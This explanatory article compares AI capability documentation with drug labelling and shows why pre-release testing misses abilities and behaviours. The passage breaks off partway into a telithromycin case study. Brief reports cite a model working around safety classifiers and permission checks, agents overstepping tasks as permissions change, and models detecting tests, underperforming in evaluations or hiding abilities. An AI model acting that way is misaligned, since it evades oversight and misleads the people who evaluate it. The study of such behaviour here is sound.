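# Why AI capability documents fall behind what models turn out to do, and what drug labelling shows about keeping them current

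## What capability documents and drug labels are, and how they come to be wrong

When a company releases an artificial intelligence (AI) model, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT and Claude, it usually publishes an account of what the model can do, how it behaves and how the company tested it. Most of that testing happens before release. Customers then use the model for months or years and find abilities the account doesn't mention, while the developer adds tools, retrains the model or changes its safeguards. Drug companies have had the same problem for much longer. They too describe a product before most of its users have tried it, and US law requires them to correct the description as evidence comes in.

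A *capability document* is any published or filed account of what an AI model can do and how it behaves. The *documentation gap* is the difference between the contents of a capability document or drug label and what people later know, or could show, about the product.

### Model cards, system cards and Model Reports

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that developers publish a model card, a record of one or two pages, with every trained model they release. The proposal was meant to fill a gap in documentation. People had discovered the biases of commercial face-analysis systems only after release, for instance when Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, found that such systems failed to detect her face.

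The proposed card has nine headings: model details, intended use, factors that may affect performance (such as the skin type of the person in a photograph), metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative results, ethical considerations, and caveats. The model details include the version and how it differs from earlier ones, so that readers can match known bugs to the right model. Mitchell and colleagues intended the card for readers ranging from engineers choosing a model to policymakers and the people a model's decisions affect. But their two worked examples were a smile detector and a detector of toxic comments, and two pages can cover much of what readers need to know about a model with a single task.

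System cards were introduced because people rarely use a model on its own. Meta published a pilot card for the software that ranks Instagram posts in *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022), which explained that the same kind of image classifier may flag harmful content in one product and choose what to show people in another. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) repeats a common comparison of the model to an engine, which can't go anywhere without the rest of the car. Companies use the terms "system card" and "model card" loosely. OpenAI and Anthropic publish system cards for their leading models, Google publishes model cards, and Microsoft publishes "Transparency Notes" that serve much the same purpose.

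These documents have become much longer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, is more than 200 pages long. Its topics include whether the model could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon, how well it finds and exploits software flaws, whether it misleads users, and how it scores on dozens of tests of coding, science and office work. Anthropic's staff ran most of the tests, and outside groups contributed some.

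Developers do revise their cards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) appeared on September 3 and had six entries in its change log by September 29. One corrects scores on a health test that OpenAI had run with the wrong settings. Others clarify wording or add appendices on new products. None records an ability that somebody outside the company discovered after release. According to Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content*, OpenAI described system cards as launch documents, in contrast to a web page of safety results that it promised to update periodically.

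The Model Report is written for the AI Office, the EU body that oversees the most advanced AI models, and contains much more than a typical reader of a system card sees. Developers of these models file the report if they sign the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the developer must describe the model's abilities and tendencies, the versions on offer and how people are expected to use them. It must also justify its judgement that the risks are acceptable, and list foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. The report includes test results, an explanation of how the testers got the model to perform, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.

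A separate Model Documentation Form covers more routine matters such as size, licensing, training data and energy use. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the AI Office and companies building on the model can request the form, but publishing it is optional.

Many people rely on these documents without being able to check them. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) names regulators, hospitals, schools and public agencies, which cannot see what changes between versions of a model. It reports that documentation "often does not evolve as models evolve" and that version records are improvised or missing.

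### The drug label

Mitchell and colleagues drew on medicine when they introduced the model card. They noted that drugs tested only on men had led to overdosing in women, and that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had responded in 1998 by requiring companies to break down trial results by age, race and gender.

To regulators, a *drug label* is the official prescribing information for a medicine, not just the sticker on the bottle. It is written for doctors and pharmacists, approved by the regulator and updated as evidence arrives. The FDA's *Frequently Asked Questions about Labeling for Prescription Medicines* describes the usual format. The label opens with a short summary called Highlights, which gives the date of the latest revision and lists recent major changes. A table of contents follows, then the full text, in up to 17 numbered sections that run from approved uses and doses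 to the advice a doctor should give the patient. If the drug can cause death or serious injury, the full text may open with a *boxed warning*, the most serious safety warning on a US label, in bold type inside a black border.

The adverse reactions section of a drug label draws on clinical trials and on *spontaneous reports*, which are reports of suspected side effects that doctors, patients or companies send in outside any planned study. A label that contains both kinds of evidence includes some side effects that the trials missed.

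The drug company drafts the label and submits it with its trial data. FDA doctors, pharmacologists, statisticians and other specialists review it, usually over several rounds of editing, and if they and the company cannot agree on the text, the FDA does not approve the drug. An AI developer, by contrast, can release a model without waiting for anyone to agree to the wording of its Model Report. It must send the report to the AI Office by the day of release, or in some cases up to 15 business days later.

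After a drug is approved, the company must revise its label once new information makes it inaccurate, false or misleading. FDA's *Prescribing Information Resources* tells companies to check their labels for outdated information at least once a year. The FDA can also order a change when it learns of a serious new risk, and it can legally require a company to conduct a further study of an approved drug, called a *postmarketing requirement*. These are all examples of an *update duty*, a legal or agreed obligation to look for new information after release, to report it, or to revise the document because of it. These duties are used regularly, since a sizeable minority of new drugs later acquire a serious new warning.

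### Abilities and behaviours

Capability documents mix claims about abilities, which are what a model can do at its best, with claims about behaviours, which are what it tends to do. Evidence that would correct one kind of claim does little to correct the other. Researchers often call abilities and behaviours capabilities and propensities, as in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026). *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system that is excellent at assigning staff to tasks but has a bias about gender or age. The bias regularly keeps the system from producing the best rota, even though it is able to.

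The difference shows up in the mathematics. With an ability, more is never worse. A standard formula from educational testing gives the chance that a system of ability θ succeeds at a task of difficulty b:

P(success) = σ(a(θ − b))

Here σ is the S-shaped logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), and a sets how steeply the chance rises with ability. The chance is one half when ability equals difficulty, and it rises as ability exceeds difficulty.

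A behaviour can be wrong in two directions. Take a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. On average these pay $10, $15 and $5. A system that is too cautious takes the $10, a reckless one goes for the $500, and both do worse than a system somewhere in between. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues therefore multiply two curves, one rising at a lower limit l and one falling at an upper limit u:

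P(success) = A · σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ))

In this formula θ is the strength of the tendency, and A scales the peak to 1. If u goes to infinity, meaning that no amount of the tendency is too much, the formula reduces to the one for abilities. In tests on six families of language models, measures of ability and tendency together predicted success better than either did alone. A document that covered only abilities would leave out information a user needs even to predict whether the model will complete a task.

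One clean success is enough to disprove a document's flat statement that a model cannot do something, but a single bad transcript is weak evidence against a statement about behaviour, which describes how often a model does something and in which situations. Anthropic reports, for example, that its monitoring caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored. That figure depends on which outputs those were. OpenAI warns that error rates on its benchmark of hard conversations do not represent average *production traffic*, the real conversations and tasks that users bring to a deployed model.

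### Elicitation and scaffolds

Even an ability is hard to pin down. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical account on which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". Testers see only how the system performed during the test and must infer its competence from that.

Suppose testers give a model 300 expense receipts and ask for the total. It answers at once and gets the sum wrong. They tell it to keep a running total, and it comes closer. Then they write a small program that opens the receipts one at a time, gives the model a calculator and sends the result back for a second check. With this program, the model gets the total right nearly every time.

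The testers were doing *elicitation*, which means getting a model to show its best performance through prompts, tools, extra computation or further training. The program they wrote is a *scaffold* (developers often say "harness"), the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a procedure for working through a task. The model in the story stayed the same, so the improvement is a *non-model gain*, one that comes from something other than a better base model. If the testers had stopped after the first attempt, they would have written in good faith that the model could not add up receipts.

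### Four ways of being wrong

A capability document can be wrong in four ways, and each has a counterpart in drugs. The illustrations in this table are invented.

| What went wrong | In AI | In drugs |
|---|---|---|
| **Missed ability:** the ability was there but testing missed it | A card rates a model as unable to read handwritten music; a week later a user gets a perfect transcription with a better prompt | Undetected side effect: a tablet harms one patient in 20,000, and the trials enrolled 3,000 |
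| **Changed use:** the model is the same, but its tools, prompts or computation improved | A model that failed at booking travel succeeds once it has a web browser | New combination or use: doctors start prescribing a tablet alongside a medicine that slows its breakdown |
| **Changed model:** the developer changed the model and left the document alone | A developer retrains a chatbot to be friendlier, and the old figures for flattery stay online | Reformulation: a company moves a drug into a slow-release capsule and keeps the old dosing advice |
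| **Different version:** the document described a version other than the one released | Testers measure an early training version; customers get one with three more weeks of training | Trial of a different product: trial patients took an injection, and pharmacies sell a pill |

Blood thinners taken by mouth are a real example of a missed effect. According to DIA Global Forum's *Around the Globe*, side-effect reports and the medical literature alerted the FDA to a risk of uterine bleeding serious enough that some patients might need surgery. A study by the Sentinel Initiative, the FDA's programme for monitoring the safety of products already on the market, corroborated the risk. In 2021 the FDA required new label wording for the whole class of drugs, although the drugs themselves had not changed. The AI equivalent is a *post-release discovery*, an ability or behaviour that somebody first shows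 after a model's release and that the capability document omits or understates.

OpenAI itself caught a change in how GPT-6 Astra was used. Twenty-six days after publishing the model's card, it added an appendix on "dots", agents that run on the same model but work for long stretches on their own initiative. It had to devise new tests for them. In one, the agent worked through a chain of tasks in which its permissions often changed without anyone telling it. OpenAI flagged the agent for overstepping its task in 8.6% of samples when there were five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7% when there were ten. None of the breaches was severe. Readers of the original card could not have found these rates, because it did not yet cover dots.

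Changes to the model or its safeguards are harder for outsiders to see, since a developer can replace a model on its own servers without changing the name customers type. OpenAI cautions that its launch figures apply to the version it tested at the time, and that later comparisons may use later versions of the same model. Safeguards can change even faster. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. According to the card's changelog, Anthropic revised the description of one set of safeguards two days later, because the original text covered only their initial version.

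A capability document may describe a different version of a model from the one released, because developers save snapshots during training and keep variants without safeguards for testing. Anthropic states that its figures for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 come from the final snapshots unless it specifies otherwise. The two products are the same model with different safeguards, so a Fable customer may be reading a result for Mythos, though Anthropic marks which one it tested.

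The drug comparison is weakest when a product's use changes. The FDA approves a medicine for particular conditions of use, which the label lists. Mitchell and colleagues wanted model cards to list intended uses too, along with uses that fall outside them. A developer can write such a list for a smile detector, but a general-purpose model is sold to do nearly anything. Almost every new tool or scaffold therefore falls within its intended use, and the developer has no obvious point at which to declare its test results out of date.

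The four errors can also look the same to outsiders. When a user reports that a model does something its card rules out, the cause could be poor elicitation, a new tool, a silent update or a test on the wrong snapshot. Missed ability and changed use are not sharply separated, but a prompt that testers could have tried before release suggests the first, and a tool that nobody had built by then suggests the second. Finding the cause means rerunning the tested version with the original set-up, then changing one thing at a time. Outsiders cannot do this if the developer has withdrawn that version or never identified it precisely.

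## Why testing before release cannot find everything

A company can test its product honestly, publish every result and still put out an incomplete document. One reason is that a few thousand patients or prompts are too few to reveal something that happens once in a hundred thousand uses. The other, which applies mainly to AI, is that testers must find the prompt or tool that brings out an ability to know that a model has it. If they fail, they cannot tell whether the model lacks the ability or they tried the wrong prompts and tools.

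### The rule of three

Suppose a drug harms a fraction p of the people who take it, and n people take it in a trial. If one patient's outcome has no bearing on another's, the chance that the trial sees no harm at all is (1 − p)^n. This chance shrinks as p grows. By convention, statisticians rule out any p so large that an empty trial would have had less than a 5% chance of happening. The borderline value, as *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* derives it, satisfies

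(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Taking logarithms of the first equation gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and therefore

p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three, which *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended for n above 30. The paper was written for surgeons, some of whom were reporting long runs of keyhole operations with no deaths or complications.

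If none of the 1,000 patients in a trial has a particular side effect, the upper bound on its rate is 3/1,000, or 0.3%. If a million people then take the drug, up to 3,000 of them could have that side effect, even though no one in the trial did. According to Medical Xpress' *Safety events common for pharmaceuticals and biologics after FDA approval* (2017), most of the pivotal trials on which the FDA bases its approvals enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less.

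The 0.3% is an upper limit, and the true rate may well be zero. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) warns that upper limits chosen out of caution can backfire when used in later calculations. Drug regulation has a similar problem. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* (Hammad, Davis and Afsar, 2024) explains that official guidance directs companies to use the rule when they assign a frequency to side effects that surfaced only after approval, which can make those side effects look more common than they are.

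Sometimes the upper bound is too high to be useful. Hammad and colleagues imagine a development programme that follows 6,000 patients for six months, or 3,000 patient-years, and sees no liver failure. The rule gives an upper bound of one case per 1,000 patient-years. If liver failure affects one person in 100,000 each year without the drug, the programme has ruled out only increases of a hundredfold or more, and could miss a drug that multiplied the risk by 50.

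The same calculation applies to a model's behaviour. If a model does something in 0.003% of its turns (a turn is one reply in a conversation), testers need to sample 3/0.00003 = 100,000 turns for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Typical test sets contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models handle billions a day (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*). In a billion turns, the same behaviour would occur about 30,000 times.

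The 0.003% comes from *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI study by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) that set out to forecast how a model would behave in production. They used it as the threshold above which their audit should notice any new kind of misbehaviour. They needed about 700,000 turns, seven times as many as the rule of three suggests, because they assumed that the audit would reliably catch a behaviour only if it appeared at least ten times. They also wanted at most a 5% chance of missing any of up to ten new kinds of misbehaviour. Meeting these conditions takes enough turns to expect about 20 sightings of a behaviour at the threshold, compared with three under the plain rule, and 20 divided by 700,000 is just under 0.003%.

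Even samples this large will usually miss much rarer failures. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of one million conversations has about a 10% chance of containing it.

### What the rule assumes

The derivation treated patients as independent, which is roughly reasonable in a trial. It is less reasonable to treat a model's turns that way, because an app may add the same block of instructions to every customer's request. If those instructions trigger a fault, they trigger it repeatedly. A sample of 100,000 turns can therefore contain far fewer than 100,000 distinct situations.

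The sample must also resemble real use. Drug trials fall short because their entry criteria exclude some of the patients who will later take the medicine. AI tests fall short in more ways. Developers often choose prompts because they are difficult or likely to provoke bad behaviour, and many tests are multiple-choice, a format few customers use. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that measured safety differs by about 5 to 20 percentage points between multiple-choice and open-ended versions of a test, and that knowing one score is not enough to predict the size of the difference.

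Models can also often distinguish tests from ordinary use, which drugs cannot do. Williams and colleagues showed transcripts to GPT-5.2 and asked it which came from tests. It labelled as tests at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each group of conventional tests and about 5% of real conversations, mostly because of obvious cues such as exam-style questions. This alone does not prove that the model acts differently under test, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts, describes experiments in which models underperformed in evaluations. The rate of a behaviour measured on prompts that look like tests may therefore not apply to other prompts.

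Finally, somebody has to recognise the event when it occurs. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who pool medical studies, advises readers who meet a claim of "zero events" to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked. The cost of a poor checker is easy to work out. If the checker catches only a fraction s of the cases, the rule bounds the rate of *caught* cases, ps, and so

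p ≈ 3/(sn)

A trial of 1,000 patients whose doctors recognise one case in ten can rule out only rates above 3%. In large AI studies the checker is usually another model following written instructions, and s, the share of cases recognised, may be close to zero for a behaviour that nobody has thought to describe. Williams and colleagues note that their graders for deceptive behaviour often rely on the model stating its intentions honestly in its written reasoning. If future models reason less legibly, s will fall, and the published rates will look better even if the models behave no better.

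### Searching for an ability

Testers can estimate how often a model behaves in a certain way by sampling its outputs. To find out whether it has an ability, they have to search for a prompt that brings the ability out. One success shows that the model has the ability, but a failure shows only that the prompts they tried did not work. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) concludes that tests can establish lower bounds on a model's abilities but not upper bounds.

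More effort helps, but testers cannot try everything. A prompt of 20 words from a vocabulary of 10,000 can take 10^80 forms, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. Nearly all are gibberish, but nobody has a list of the ones that matter. Testers also have no principled way to know when they have found the best set-up for a model. Barnett and Thiergart cite a security test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of software flaws of one common kind, until another team's scaffold raised the figure to 71%.

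Test results are not always a lower bound on what a model can do, because a high score can also overstate its abilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that models can use shortcuts to pick the right option in a multiple-choice test, and that benchmark results often overstate how useful a system is in practice. Even a genuine success proves only that the model can do that task under those conditions, not that it can do the messier version found at work. The same document can therefore understate what a skilled user will get out of a model and overstate what an ordinary user will.

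Testers' failures are more informative if the testers have advantages that outsiders lack. A developer can give its testers a version of the model without safety training, or let them train it further on the dangerous task. If well-equipped specialists then fail, an amateur with the public version will probably fail too. Barnett and Thiergart accept this reasoning in principle for misuse by people, but list conditions under which it would fail. If the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or somebody steals them, attackers have the same advantages as the testers. National intelligence agencies may be more skilled than the testers, and their abilities are secret. Further training also needs examples, and nobody has examples of an attack that no human has yet invented.

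Testers could also be wrong because the model might be holding back. Extra training can sometimes undo this, but Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, uses a mathematical model to show that some kinds of concealment escape every test of behaviour. If an examiner cannot tell two kinds of answer apart, a student who can is able to hide it, because the marks will be the same either way. But a student who misses a difference that the examiner sees will eventually reveal this. The examiner can therefore detect a student's weaknesses but not hidden abilities beyond the examiner's own. Harder questions do not help, but an examiner who can draw finer distinctions might. Mahran's proof concerns only the ability to draw distinctions, which is necessary but not sufficient for doing a task, and it assumes an idealised model with no memory between questions. Still, it shows that anyone who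 infers from behaviour alone that a model lacks an ability is also assuming that the model cooperated.

The statement "The model cannot do X" in a capability document covers every possible set-up, but the evidence for it comes from only a few. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers about AI capabilities, describes a claim that doesn't explain how the capability was elicited as a claim about a testing configuration. "Our team did not get the model to do X in this many attempts with these tools" is a weaker statement, but it stays true after someone else succeeds.

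### Gains from outside the model

Testing before release could not find everything even if nothing changed afterwards, and in practice the number of things to test keeps growing. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) observed that a model might later use, as tools, other models released after its developer tested it. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, sorts such capability gains from outside the model into three main kinds.

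*Inference gain* comes from using more computation when the model runs. A user can let it reason for longer, or run it many times and keep the best answer. Suppose a model solves a task in 2% of attempts and the user can recognise a correct solution. A tester who makes five attempts has about a 10% chance of seeing a success. A user who makes 100 attempts with the same model has an 87% chance, since 1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 0.87.

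*Systems gain* comes from what people build around the model: tools, elaborate prompts, teams of cooperating agents, or extra training for a narrow purpose. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that most products built on a model add little to what it can do. Their example of one that added a lot is Google's Big Sleep, which gave a language model a code browser and a debugger. Big Sleep became the first such agent to find a "zero-day", a software flaw unknown to the people responsible for fixing it.

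*Asset gain* comes from combining the model with something its testers could not obtain, such as classified data, specialised hardware or a government's unpublished expertise. A developer without the asset cannot measure the gain. Goemans and colleagues say they cannot estimate its size either, though it matters only for the few organisations that hold such assets.

They argue from these that testing before release is becoming structurally weaker, so better-run tests would not fully solve the problem. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so few organisations do it and regulators know who they are. Scaffolds and extra computation are cheap by comparison, so far more people can experiment with them, and once one of them publishes a scaffold that works, everybody can copy it. Better base models also get more out of complicated scaffolds, so each new model brings more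 combinations worth trying, and the developer has only until release to try them.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from extra computation at the time of use (inference) and from post-training, the further training that follows a model's first long pass through its data. This supports Goemans and colleagues' case on inference. It gives less evidence of how much outsiders add later, because the developer does most post-training before release and can test the result, and Goemans and colleagues leave standard post-training out of their definition.

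Goemans and colleagues also answer the objection that the base model is still the main constraint, and so the right thing for regulators to watch. A scaffold cannot make a weak model brilliant, and they acknowledge that many of the most impressive demonstrations, including Big Sleep, used models at or near the frontier. Inference gains also depend on the model, since using more computation with earlier models did little until developers trained models to make use of it. Goemans and colleagues reply that gains from outside the base model let more people do something dangerous, even if the best model still limits what is possible. They want to add other kinds of oversight to testing, not replace it.

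This reply works better for policy than for documents. A capability document describes one model, and it is wrong if that model turns out to do more than the document allows, even if a better model could do more still. Its accuracy therefore depends on how much of the model's eventual ability a diligent tester could have seen on release day. Goemans and colleagues give examples but do not measure this proportion, and they call for better measurements. If it were a steady 10%, developers could add a margin. An experiment in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) suggests that it varies, because the same scaffold took one model to the top of the scale on one measure and left another model unchanged.

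Nobody can find the absolute limit of what a model can do, so Goemans and colleagues favour a more modest standard, which they say developers are already moving towards: "what capabilities can an actor with given resources elicit over a given timespan?" A document written this way might state that a graduate student with $5,000 of computing and three months would probably fail at a certain task. Testers can check that claim by hiring a few graduate students to attempt the task. The claim also goes out of date predictably, because computing gets cheaper and published scaffolds improve, so the same student can do more with the same money a year later. Even so, Goemans and colleagues doubt that developers can anticipate everything users will get a model to do.

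### How far the drug comparison holds

The comparison with drugs holds well for behaviours such as flattery and fabricating sources, which have rates, as rashes do, that a large enough sample will measure. AI is easier in one respect, because a model's replies are known to come from the model, whereas doctors must ask whether a patient's liver would have failed without the drug. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a study of a painkiller already on the market, planned for 1,250 patients. By the rule of three, no liver problems among them would have put the rate below 2.4 per 1,000. But about 16 of the patients were expected to have liver problems, so the study needed a comparison group. Testing a model needs no such group to establish the source of a reply, although investigators may still argue about how far a user provoked it.

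Dangerous abilities fit the comparison badly, because the important number is a maximum. Jones and colleagues, who work mostly at Anthropic, make the distinction precise. Give each query i a probability p_i that the model's answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Over n queries, the chance of at least one bad answer is

1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2) … (1 − p_n)

The worst-query risk is the highest probability that any single prompt will produce a harmful output. Suppose one prompt in a million reliably extracts instructions for a poison and the rest never do. A random sample of 100,000 prompts has about a 90% chance of missing that prompt, and the average failure rate is a negligible one in a million. But if a user finds the prompt and posts it online, it will work for everyone who copies it. A drug's side effects, such as a rash, don't spread from one patient to others in this way.

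Release is a much larger search than the testers' own. If one user in a million would find a prompt that reveals a capability the testers missed, three million users give a 95% chance that at least one of them will (the rule of three in reverse). Drug regulators rely on reports from the field, and the case for doing so is even stronger for AI models. Their interest in how common a problem is doesn't carry over, because a prompt that others can reuse matters however rare it is in ordinary traffic.

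Jones and colleagues offer developers a partial way to predict how a model will behave across more queries than they can test. They estimate p_i for each query in a small test set, then extrapolate from the ten highest values to larger numbers of queries. When they used 900 queries to predict the worst case among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for misuse came within a factor of ten of the true value. Drug companies have no close equivalent, because they cannot repeat a patient's first dose. But the method assumes that future queries come from the same pool as the test queries, and a new scaffold changes that pool.

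A drug company needs years for a new trial, but an AI developer can also retest a model much faster. The bank Nubank tests its customer-service agents on simulated conversations, and *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) reports that batches of 100 ran in under ten minutes. At that pace, 100,000 conversations would take about a week, even with the batches run one at a time. Most of the engineering work went into building and maintaining a realistic imitation of the bank's systems. Drug regulators' practice of naming someone who must look again is still worth copying, because someone has to run even a quick test, and rerunning last year's tests will not reveal an ability they weren't designed to detect.

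A drug's molecule stays the same after approval. Doctors prescribe it to new patients and alongside new medicines, but these changes are slow enough for a yearly check of the label to make sense. Chatbot users can switch on a new tool overnight. Williams and colleagues found that for the typical category of misbehaviour, rates varied more within one model's time in service than between that model and its successor, though OpenAI was also changing the instructions it gave the models during those months. Drug labels tie their statements to particular doses and conditions of use. AI results similarly need a date and a description of the tools, prompts and computation used to produce them. A yearly review alone suits AI less well, because a new tool or a widely shared scaffold is a better reason to test again than the passing of a year.

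Correcting an AI model after release is sometimes easier than correcting a drug and sometimes impossible. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can block a newly discovered prompt for every customer at once, while a drug company has to reach pharmacies and patients. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a developer cannot recall a model's weights once it has published them. Users can also remove the safeguards from such a model, though the developer can still correct the document.

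## How often drug labels turn out to be incomplete

About a third of new US drugs receive a serious safety notice after approval. Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017), in *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, followed all 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. By February 2017, when the typical drug had been on the market for almost 12 years, there had been 123 safety events, affecting 71 of the 222 drugs (32%). The events were 3 withdrawals for safety reasons, 61 boxed warnings that the FDA added after approval, and 59 safety communications, which are public notices about a risk. The median time from approval to a drug's first event was 4.2 years, and a quarter of the affected drugs had their first event after six years or more.

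The delay arose partly because the trials behind the original labels were small and short. A six-month trial, however large, would miss harm that takes a year to develop.

The event rate varied with the type of drug and how the FDA approved it. Psychiatric drugs had 3.8 times the rate of the comparison group. The rate was about twice as high for biologics (medicines made from living cells or organisms) and for drugs that the FDA approved close to its deadline for a decision. The same was true of drugs given accelerated approval, which lets a company rely on a stand-in measure, such as tumour shrinkage, before it has shown that patients live longer or feel better. But drugs that the FDA reviewed in under 200 days had less than half the event rate of drugs with longer reviews, so a quick review was not in itself a bad sign.

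Expedited approval looked worse when Mostaghim and colleagues compared it directly with standard approval, in a *BMJ* study discussed in Doshi's *Speed vs safety in the FDA's new drug approvals* (2017). Of the 382 drugs they started with, 135 had gone through an expedited programme. They paired 96 of these with a standard-route drug of the same class that the FDA had approved within three years of it. The expedited drugs averaged 0.94 safety-related label changes a year, 38% more than the 0.68 for the others. Their rate of changes to boxed warnings and contraindications (the circumstances in which nobody should take the drug) was 48% higher, with a 95% confidence interval from 7% to 106%. Changes were common in both groups, with 1,710 across the 192 drugs, or about nine each.

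The two studies' findings are somewhat at odds, because most of the expedited drugs had the FDA's six-month priority review. The findings may differ partly because Mostaghim and colleagues counted every change to the safety wording, while Downing and colleagues counted only serious events and separated the effect of review time from that of accelerated approval. But Mostaghim and colleagues also found a higher rate of changes to the most serious label sections. Neither study establishes whether faster review causes harm.

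Drugs for rare diseases often reach the market after small trials. *Postmarketing safety of orphan drugs* (Fan, Chan and colleagues, 2022) tracked 214 drugs with "orphan" status, which the FDA grants mainly to treatments for diseases affecting 200,000 or fewer people in the US. Over a median of 6.7 years, 69% had at least one safety-related label change. Only 14.5% had a severe event, meaning a withdrawal, a suspension or a change to a boxed warning. In most of those cases the FDA strengthened a boxed warning that the drug had carried from the start, and only eight drugs gained their first.

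Orphan drugs for long-term use had 2.8 times as many label changes in their first five years as other orphan drugs. That fits the worry that short trials miss side effects, though Fan and colleagues suggest the difference could also arise because patients with diseases that progress quickly die before side effects appear.

The share of labels that prove incomplete depends largely on what counts as incomplete. Changes to the safety wording are close to routine. Serious notices affect roughly a quarter to a third of drugs. The medical news outlet AJMC reports 23.2% for 560 drugs, from a study of the 2007 FDA Amendments Act. Withdrawals are rare. *How safe are new drugs?* found that 22 of the 528 new drugs that Canada approved from 1990 to 2009, or 4.2%, later left the market.

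Some of the worst side effects take much longer to surface. *Consequences to patients, clinicians, and manufacturers when very serious adverse drug reactions are identified* (Bennett, Hoque and colleagues, 2020) covers 20 very serious reactions to 15 drugs and one medical device. Doctors published the first report of a reaction a median of 7.5 years after approval. Twelve of the drugs received a boxed warning, a median of another 7.5 years later.

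The researchers deliberately chose extreme cases. They asked members of their network, the Southern Network on Adverse Reactions (SONAR), for examples rather than searching systematically, and kept only products with more than $1 billion in sales whose removal from the market FDA advisers had discussed. The 7.5-year figure therefore can't be generalized to all drugs, but the cases do show causes of delay unrelated to statistics. The makers of four drugs paid $1.7 billion in criminal fines for failing to tell the FDA and doctors about the reactions. Of 18 doctors who had reported a reaction, 11 said they had suffered for it, and five of them described verbal threats from the manufacturer.

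### From a suspicion to a signal

Much of the search for unlisted side effects begins with spontaneous reports. Becker (2026), in *Regulatory challenges and current policy for cardiotoxicity detection in oncology drug development*, says a valid report must contain an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, a suspected drug and an adverse event. The reporter does not have to show that the drug caused the event. Because patients fall ill for many reasons, one report is weak evidence, so regulators look for patterns across a database of reports.

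The usual method is disproportionality analysis, which checks whether a side effect makes up an unusually large share of one drug's reports. Suppose a database holds 1,000 reports about a new antibiotic, 20 of which mention liver failure. It also holds 200,000 reports about all other drugs, and 1,000 of those mention liver failure. (The numbers are invented.) The proportional reporting ratio, or PRR, is

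PRR = (20/1,000) / (1,000/200,000) = 2% / 0.5% = 4

Liver failure makes up four times as large a share of the antibiotic's reports as of other drugs' reports. *Factors Affecting the Timing of Signal Detection of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hashiguchi, Imai and colleagues, 2015) uses a common rule for declaring a signal, which requires a PRR above 2, at least three reports, and a chi-squared statistic above 4. A chi-squared statistic that high means chance alone would rarely produce such a difference. The invented antibiotic easily meets all three conditions.

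The PRR is calculated from counts of reports, not patients, so a PRR of 4 doesn't mean that the antibiotic makes liver failure four times as likely. If 20,000 people took the antibiotic, 20 cases would be one in 1,000. If 20 million people took it, they would be one in a million, but the PRR would still be 4.

The ratio can also change when the drug's risk to the liver hasn't. If a newspaper story prompts another 1,000 people to report headaches from the antibiotic, liver failure drops to 1% of its reports and the PRR drops to 2, which is no longer above the threshold. If the story is about liver failure instead, doctors may report cases they otherwise wouldn't have, and the PRR will rise.

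A signal is a reason to investigate further. Researchers may compare the medical records of people who did and did not take the drug, or run a randomised trial. Both methods provide a known number of patients and a comparison group, which the reports lack.

The FDA can change a drug's label when there is "reasonable evidence of a causal association", a standard quoted in *A time-indexed reference standard of adverse drug reactions* (Harpaz, Odgers and colleagues, 2014). The cause need not be definitively established. The evidence can come from animal studies, clinical trials, spontaneous reports or single case studies. The FDA does not document how its panels weigh this evidence.

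### Telithromycin, from launch to label change

The antibiotic telithromycin, sold as Ketek, had problems even before it was approved. In April 2001, the FDA's outside advisers recommended against approving it unless the company demonstrated its safety in a large trial, according to BioCentury's *Political science* (2006). The company then ran Study 3014. *Grassley slams FDA for citing fraudulent safety study*, from Senator Grassley's office, quotes an FDA memorandum of March 25, 2004, that found "multiple instances of fraud" in the trial.

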